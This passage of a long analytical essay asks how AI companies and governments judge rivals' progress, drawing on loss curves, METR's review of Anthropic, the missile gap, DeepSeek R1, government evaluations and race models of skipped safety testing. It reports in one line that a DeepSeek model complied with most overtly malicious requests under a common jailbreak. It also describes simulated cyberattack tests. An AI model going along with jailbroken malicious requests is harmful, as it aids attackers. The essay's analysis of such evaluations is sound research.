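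OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were. This could have hidden some progress in 2024 and 2025 and made the later acceleration look too large. The effect is probably small for code, and it can't explain the steep fall in 2026 if OpenAI used the same tokenizer throughout that year.

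The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the data but questions what they mean. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If this is right, the average over the whole period is more informative than either line. The loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, or roughly 0.04 a year, which is about twice the slow rate and a little over a quarter of the fast one.

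gw's explanation fits the timing well, and it uses only information that was already public. A careful rival could have guessed in spring 2026 that OpenAI's pretraining had recovered, though not by how much. Many outsiders had drawn the wrong conclusion from the long flat stretch. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as evidence at last from a closed company that the method hadn't reached its limits.

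### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warned that it does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, he added that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought big gains on the capability index with almost no change in loss.

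The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, yet GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's index and GPT-5.5 scored 158 on Epoch AI's. The two scales aren't identical, but they are close enough to show that models with similar losses can score around 20 points apart, which is about a year of progress at the recent pace.

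The opposite has also happened. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break at that time. In a short research note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write. A model that reasons more effectively over a thousand tokens can beat one that predicts text better. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, its benchmark scores could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this only as a possible explanation.

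Even for pretraining alone, nobody can tell who leads by laying the two companies' curves side by side, because the companies measured different things.

Losses are hard to compare partly because models use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 200. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 0.80 per token. If the second's splits it into 200, its loss is 1.00. That difference of 0.20 is nearly as large as OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, even though the two models in the example predict equally well. Real tokenizers do vary this much in design. The one for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models has 201,088 different tokens, according to OpenAI, about twice as many as GPT-4's.

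Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, since both models would then score 0.20. But the scores would still depend on the test text. Computer code is easier to predict than most prose because it is full of repeated names and fixed patterns. Anthropic used different text, and it can't run its models on OpenAI's private code. Even on the same text, a model trained on more code of that kind would have an advantage that didn't carry over to other subjects.

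The shapes of the curves are easier to compare than their levels. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. These shapes are probably the most useful thing the two companies learned about each other. Anthropic learned how abruptly OpenAI's pretraining had recovered, and OpenAI learned that Anthropic hadn't gone through the same long stall, but neither learned who is ahead.

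### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment came closer to an insider's view than anything an outside group had published. The team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

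METR estimates that Anthropic's index scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, which includes models from all developers. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. In that case, 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' inflated scores could then have raised the industry's earlier record and hidden part of the real acceleration, which would make 1.9 the more accurate figure.

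The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If, for example, OpenAI went from 6 points a year to 12, and Anthropic later went from 7 to 14, Anthropic's pace would have doubled. But because OpenAI was setting the industry record before Anthropic took over, the record's growth would have increased only from 12 points a year to 14, a factor of about 1.2.

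On this view, Anthropic's gain was similar to one OpenAI had made earlier, and there is no particular reason to expect another. The public data are sparse, but the argument explains how the two figures can differ even if all the scores are correct. It also shows why a company shouldn't judge its lead by its own acceleration, since staff who see their progress double may think they are pulling away when they are partly catching up.

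The causes of Anthropic's acceleration also matter to rivals, who can buy chips for experiments but can't buy Anthropic's best internal model. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing research, and Lorica reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR should have paid more attention to the computing power used for experiments. Faster researchers need more of it to test their ideas, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy more. After accounting for this compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

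Readers can't settle this because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence. Its agreement with METR let it redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. A table in the assessment lists which kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

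Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspected that the material Anthropic was keeping from its rivals included its pretraining losses, though Calvin had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic published some of what it had removed within a month, after OpenAI published its own figures. A company's judgment about what would help a rival may depend a good deal on what that rival has already revealed.

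Full access would still have left some doubt. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Still, insiders had been more accurate than informed outsiders. METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

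### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Even when insiders have a good estimate, the public may get a less informative version. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version contained a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

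The public wording was consistent with the estimate. Anthropic also disclosed that it had become less confident because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, as Benzinga (2026) reported at the time. But a reader told only that the number is below 2 could reasonably guess 1.3 or 1.5, and nobody can measure research speed well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative.

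The number 2 was especially important for Anthropic because, under its safety policy, the company crosses a threshold when its overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Overall progress is closely related to the speed of research, but not quite the same. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

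Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but hadn't taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version. A rival judging Anthropic's pace from public documents could therefore find "not yet", "imminently", "plausibly" and "already", all within three months.

### Asking the staff

Companies also gauge how fast they are moving by asking employees, which is easy but unreliable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models weren't close to automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

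METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it could do so only because its own tests of the model pointed the same way and nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the survey and much of the rest of Anthropic's case were not public.

METR had good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks they did with the tools took 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people haven't necessarily become better at judging their effect.

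In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, and by the autumn their informal estimates had reached about twelve times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that even the lower estimate, taken literally, would require AI to be as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

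One can check such answers roughly against measured progress. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's for the speed of improvements in software, meaning better training methods rather than more chips:

software speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in research computing)^0.45

With computing held fixed, a fourfold gain in labour makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain makes it about 3.9 times as fast. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress, as METR thinks Anthropic has, would require software progress two to three times as fast as before. The 2.1 figure is near the bottom of that range, and the 3.9 figure is above it. But Cotra argues that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace might take a tenfold gain in labour. More computing for experiments would reduce the labour gain needed.

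The staff's answers aren't absurd, and METR's results make the fourfold estimate easier to believe than it was in the spring. But staff estimates are still a poor way to compare companies. If one company's employees report a twelvefold gain and another's report a threefold gain, the difference could come from the models, the wording of the question or the mood in the office.

### Leaked judgments of rivals

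Companies rarely publish what they think of their competitors, but some of their assessments have come out through leaks and lawsuits. These are a biased sample, since an alarming memo is more likely to leak than a reassuring one.

In December 2018 Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year, emailed its leaders that OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant compared with Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during its dispute with him. OpenAI later became a major rival to Google, but Musk wasn't necessarily wrong, because it first raised a billion dollars from Microsoft and then far more, which was the kind of change he had said it needed.

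A Google researcher judged the competition less accurately in spring 2023. In an internal document titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", the researcher argued that open models were catching up astonishingly fast and that neither company had a lasting advantage over them. One of the main pieces of evidence was Vicuna, a small model that its developers had trained on conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4, used as the judge, had rated Vicuna's answers at about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT's.

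Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) soon found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained this way copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. People rated their answers highly, but the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples didn't cover. More than three years later, the best open-weight models were still months behind. They also came from companies with large budgets, whereas the results praised in the memo came from hobbyists who spent a few hundred dollars.

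The memo was right that leads would be short. GPT-4 led for about a year, and no model has led for that long since. In October 2026, a model about to become open-weight scored higher than every OpenAI model on one index. But the memo's author was wrong about open models, having trusted a public test that made them look better than they were. Knowing Google's own systems didn't prevent that mistake, and an outsider could have made it too.

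Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more accurate about Google in late 2025. In a memo that leaked in November, around the launch of Gemini 3, he warned staff that Google's progress could cause "temporary economic headwinds" but said OpenAI was catching up fast. In early December he declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to focus on improving ChatGPT. He reportedly also told staff that a coming model had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests.

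Later events mostly support Altman. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply about three months after the first memo leaked. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too close to separate on Epoch AI's index. By October GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, but it shared first place with a model from Anthropic, so Google wasn't the only company Altman had to worry about. He had an advantage over the Google researcher because the claim that OpenAI would catch up depended largely on its own unreleased models, which he could see. He also had reasons to alarm his staff and to reassure them, so the memo wasn't a neutral forecast.

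## What has happened when a gap was misjudged?

Governments and investors also misjudge gaps, and their mistakes can do more damage than a mistaken memo inside Google. In the late 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon be far ahead in long-range missiles, although it had hardly any. In January 2025, many people concluded that a Chinese company had matched the best American AI for about $5.6 million. The second belief was closer to the truth, but many of the investors and politicians who acted on it hadn't looked closely at the evidence.

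### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first two artificial satellites that autumn. By December, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the "missile gap" was the difference between forecasts like this and the number of ICBMs the United States planned to have.

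The agencies had good evidence that the missile worked, because they could detect almost all successful test flights. They knew much less about how many the Soviets were building. Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, called the evidence on production "fragmentary and equivocal" in a draft briefing note from February 1961, which appears in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He wrote that the estimators would rather have given no numbers, but that the threat was too important to leave them out.

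They therefore worked partly from what Soviet industry could produce. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), the low forecast in a February 1960 estimate assumed the output of one factory, and the high forecast assumed two. Analysts also relied on Soviet boasts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact.

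Some of the evidence suggested a slower Soviet build-up. A panel of American missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel stopped believing that the Soviets had a crash programme, yet it still allowed for 400 to 500 Soviet missiles by late 1962. In February 1960 the CIA had not identified a single launch site. The estimators decided that there could still be missiles they hadn't found, which was reasonable while they could see so little of the country.

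| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Main forecast of February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main forecast for mid-1961, only about a year and a half ahead, was 35 to 50 times too high.

Several groups stood to gain from the belief. The Air Force, which ran the American ICBM programme, gave the highest long-term forecasts, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, preferred the low ones. Democrats could accuse President Eisenhower's Republican administration of neglecting the country's defences. At a Senate hearing in January 1960, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" for the threat had changed, since a defence secretary had testified the year before that the Soviets could soon lead by three to one. Khrushchev gained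 too, because other governments credited him with a force he hadn't built.

John F. Kennedy came to office promising to close the missile gap, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (2024). He wasn't necessarily lying about it. The CIA's director had told him and Johnson, his running mate, about the disagreements between the agencies in July 1960, but the main forecast had hardly changed by the election in November.

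The United States hurried to build missiles of its own. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) argues that this rush wasn't needed to deter a Soviet attack, and that it hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning. But belief in a missile gap can't explain the whole build-up. The American ICBM programme began before Sputnik, and in February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort, according to Military Wiki. The administration still sped up its newest missiles that spring, and the country eventually deployed about a thousand ICBMs.

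McNamara had seen photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet ICBM launchers were most likely to be, but had positively identified only three ICBM complexes, all under construction. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the estimate of Soviet strength at the time to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers.

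A rough calculation shows why the forecasts fell so suddenly. At eight launchers per complex, the typical number in the new estimate, 140 launchers would have needed about 18 complexes. If each complex had an even chance of being in the half the agencies couldn't see, the chance of missing all 18 was 1 in 2^18, or about 1 in 260,000. Real sites aren't scattered at random, so the odds weren't that extreme, but the absence of launchers in the photographs was still strong evidence against a force that large.

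Even the September 1961 estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet ICBMs was too high. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, who recalled that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets "exactly four" ICBMs against about forty American ones. The declassified text doesn't give that figure for the whole Soviet force, so Ellsberg was probably remembering a later correction. The American lead was between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1 on the September numbers, and 10 to 1 on the corrected number.

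The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller model. The agencies had assumed that a country able to build a weapon, with good reasons to want it, would build it quickly. They had been right about shorter-range missiles, for which the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers, mostly within range of Europe.

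Better evidence also improved the forecasts. The September estimate predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented, believing that the Soviets already had about 50 and would have about 250 by mid-1963. One of its four main reasons was that Soviet foreign policy was aggressive, which is weak evidence of how many launchers the Soviets had.

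### Where the comparison with AI fails

Belfield and Ruhl compare the missile gap with warnings in Washington of an "AI gap" with China. They cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argued that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that faking them could lead other countries to spend heavily on abilities that may be unachievable. If she is right, mistakes like the missile gap are more likely with AI.

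Misjudgments about who leads in AI could also last longer than those in earlier arms races. As CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out, people could see who led those races by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. A satellite photo of a data centre gives only a rough idea of the computing power inside and doesn't show how good the models are. Counting a rival's chips gives only an indirect estimate of its progress, much as counting factories would have for Soviet missiles.

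AI is easier to judge in another way, because anyone can try a rival's released model, or download it if its weights are open, whereas the CIA couldn't test-fire a Soviet missile. Most of the serious uncertainty is therefore about models that developers keep internal.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military competition in AI doesn't count as an arms race under an established definition, because spending is too low. That was a good reason to avoid the term for military AI in 2021, but it applies less well to the frontier companies now that one of them spends nearly $10 billion on computing in a quarter.

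An article in Lawfare argues that when a leading AI company speeds up, its competitors may speed up too, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and competitors soon learned that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own.

### DeepSeek R1 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and within a week its chatbot was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Many commentators concluded that China had caught up for almost no money. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

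The scores were real and outsiders could check them. The cost came from a paper DeepSeek had published in December about V3, the model it then developed into R1. The calculation was simple:

cost = chip-hours × assumed rental price = 2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so the run took the equivalent of about 57 days. The $2 was an assumed hourly rent. The total left out earlier research and experiments, as the paper stated. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

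The figure didn't include turning V3 into R1 either, but DeepSeek later put the cost of that at only $294,000. The research was a much larger omission. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, almost 900 times DeepSeek's figure, but that covered a year of work on many models, including failed experiments, while DeepSeek's figure covered one successful training run.

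DeepSeek gained users and a worldwide reputation from the belief that it had caught up cheaply. Opponents of export controls could cite R1 as proof that the controls had failed. American companies that wanted government help or less regulation could cite DeepSeek as a frightening competitor.

Investors reacted first. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips if a frontier model cost only $6 million. That would be true if developers kept building models of the same quality, but when training gets cheaper they can also spend the same money on a better model.

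### Amodei's reply

Two days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that DeepSeek's progress was roughly what one should expect. By the estimate quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, DeepSeek's model was close to American models seven to ten months older. It had cost a good deal less, though the difference was much smaller than people were saying.

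Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, which would make a model 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper after seven to ten months. He also thought V3 was enough weaker than the American models to explain another factor of two, so the expected difference is 4.5 to 6.3 times. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million to $50 million, DeepSeek's run was about four to nine times cheaper. The expected difference explains most of that, but it depends on Amodei's own estimate of how much weaker V3 was.

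Amodei had an interest in the answer because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier in an article with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser. He then wrote in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Supporters could also have cited a failure by DeepSeek as evidence that the controls worked, so R1 by itself was poor evidence for the policy. Amodei made a better argument about the future, when he expected the most powerful systems to need millions of chips, which China would struggle to get under the controls.

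The government followed this advice only briefly. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports to China of Nvidia's H20, another chip designed to comply with the rules, but in July it told Nvidia it would grant them. The same month, the White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate Chinese frontier models.

### What the government tests found

CAISI published its first DeepSeek results in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a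 common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's tests couldn't show whether the alarm in January had been justified, because they included GPT-5, which came out more than six months after R1. CAISI's duties include advancing American leadership in AI, so a reader might also wonder whether it looked hard enough for DeepSeek's strengths.

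The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 is more convincing. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

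By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. A few of CAISI's scores show where the difference came from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
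| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 was within five points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the first three tests and 14 to 17 points behind on the last three, although CAISI had run only part of the cybersecurity test on V4 and estimated the rest. On CAISI's overall scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

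CAISI estimated that the next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was about six months behind in general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, judged it probably closer to the frontier than R1 had been in January 2025. If he is right, the gap was wider at the time of Nvidia's record fall than it was in 2026.

The claim that China had caught up returned in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. On Artificial Analysis's index it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of them recent. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

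The British and American institutes tested K3 on cyberattacks that month and found a large gap between it and the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models completed it in six and seven. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of them.

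These were preliminary results from a small set of tests, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. The results don't refute Fedasiuk's claim about general ability, but "caught up" was wrong for cyberattacks.

The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed every OpenAI model on Artificial Analysis's index in October. In results dated 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. That is a lag of about four months measured to Kimi's release, or five measured to the publication of its weights. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

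### Who was right about DeepSeek

DeepSeek's cost figure was accurate for what it covered, but people were wrong to treat it as the cost of catching up. Investors who expected demand for chips to fall were also wrong. Developers went on to buy far more computing power than before, and Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion by October 2025.

Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months is close to CAISI's later figure of eight, though it was near the high end of the estimates made at the time. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of only three months from 2023 to October 2025, but its benchmarks probably make those models look better than they are. The reasoning model R1 came out only four months after o1-preview. But if OpenAI had already kept o1 secret for about ten months, as Redwood Research reported, its real lead in reasoning models was over a year.

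It is much less clear whether export controls caused the gap. Amodei's theory predicts an eight-month lag, but larger American budgets could produce the same lag, and so could Chinese developers learning from American models after their release. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. The report also lists near-frontier performance as one reason American companies were adopting Chinese models.

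### Alarm and complacency

In both the missile gap and the panic over R1, people were alarmed because they believed a rival had pulled ahead or caught up. Alarm isn't always a mistake, even when it turns out to be unfounded, because a government that waits for certainty may find out too late. Belfield and Ruhl think American scientists were right to start work on an atomic bomb in 1942 because they knew so little about the German programme, even though Hitler decided against a crash effort that June. The Air Force's error in September 1961 is harder to defend, since it kept its high estimates after the photographs had arrived.

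Lutnick's statement shows the opposite error, complacency about one's own lead. CAISI's evidence in September 2025 supported the claim that DeepSeek's models were behind, perhaps well behind in some skills, but Lutnick's word "dominates" suggested a lasting advantage. Within eight months CAISI had found a DeepSeek model that was usually cheaper than its closest American equivalent. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had also risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so many people evidently thought a model some months behind was good enough.

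Watching only the size of the gap can also make people complacent. AISI's December results suggest that the gap in cyberattack skills has broadly held since July, while downloadable models have become much more capable. In June 2026 the public could use Mythos 5 only as Fable 5, with Anthropic's safeguards. By November anyone with enough computing power could download a Moonshot model that did about as well on AISI's new tests and remove its safeguards, and Moonshot had no way to recall it.

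## Why would a close race lead a developer to cut safety checks short?

An AI developer that fears a rival can respond quickly by doing less testing before it uses or releases one of its models, whereas American officials who believed in the missile gap could respond only by building more missiles, which took years. Researchers have studied the temptation to cut testing with formal models of how self-interested competitors would act under stated rules. These formal models can't show how much testing any company skips, but they help identify when skipping it would benefit a developer, which depends partly on how close the race is or seems to be.

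### A race that only one team can win

In the best-known model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team. Capability and safety are measured in the same unit, so a team with 0.1 more capability than a rival can choose 0.1 more safety and still match the rival's score.

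Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster.

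Suppose first that all teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up to overtake. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by more than the lead. It therefore compares two payoffs:

overtaking = leader's safety − lead

letting the leader win = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

Overtaking pays only if the leader's safety is above lead / enmity, so the leader stops there:

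leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If enmity is 0.5, the runner-up values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own. With a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.1, but winning would then be worth just under 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.2, or 0.1, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20%.

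The formula gives the safest of several stable outcomes. If the runner-up dropped all its precautions even though it expected to lose, a leader with a lead of 0.1 could set its safety no higher than 0.1 without losing the race.

In this model, a company well ahead of its rivals spends its lead on safety, so the danger is greatest when the race is close. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. At lower enmities, the leader can be more careful, because the runner-up would rather lose than win dangerously. Bova and colleagues use this to argue for profit-sharing. If the winner had to give half its prize to good causes, and the teams considered those donations 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 would in effect fall to about 0.31. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety would then be 0.32 instead of 0.2.

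Another objection is that unsafe products lose customers. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *ai arms race* argued that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. In the model, safety only slows a team down. The model could account for customers by setting a minimum safety level. If nobody would buy an AI with a safety below 0.3, a leader with a lead of 0.1 could choose 0.4, because the runner-up couldn't go low enough to overtake it.

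Customers could therefore help a lot, but they can punish only the failures they notice. A model that is excellent at office work may also help someone build a weapon, and most customers would never find out. Customers also have no influence over a model that a company uses only internally.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability, as above. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means capability matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by cutting safety.

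With no information, every team has the same chance of winning. Cutting safety a little makes winning slightly more likely, but it also makes a win less valuable. The two effects balance when

safety = highest possible capability / (enmity × number of teams)

A team that knows only its own capability chooses

safety = own capability / (enmity × (number of teams − 1) + 1)

In both cases safety can't exceed 1. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

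| Enmity | Highest possible capability | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when developers don't know how capable any team is, including their own, but companies that can test their models aren't in that position. They are closest to the second case, since they know their own systems well and their rivals' internal models badly. For them, the relevant change is therefore learning more about rivals, which in this model can make the race either safer or more dangerous.

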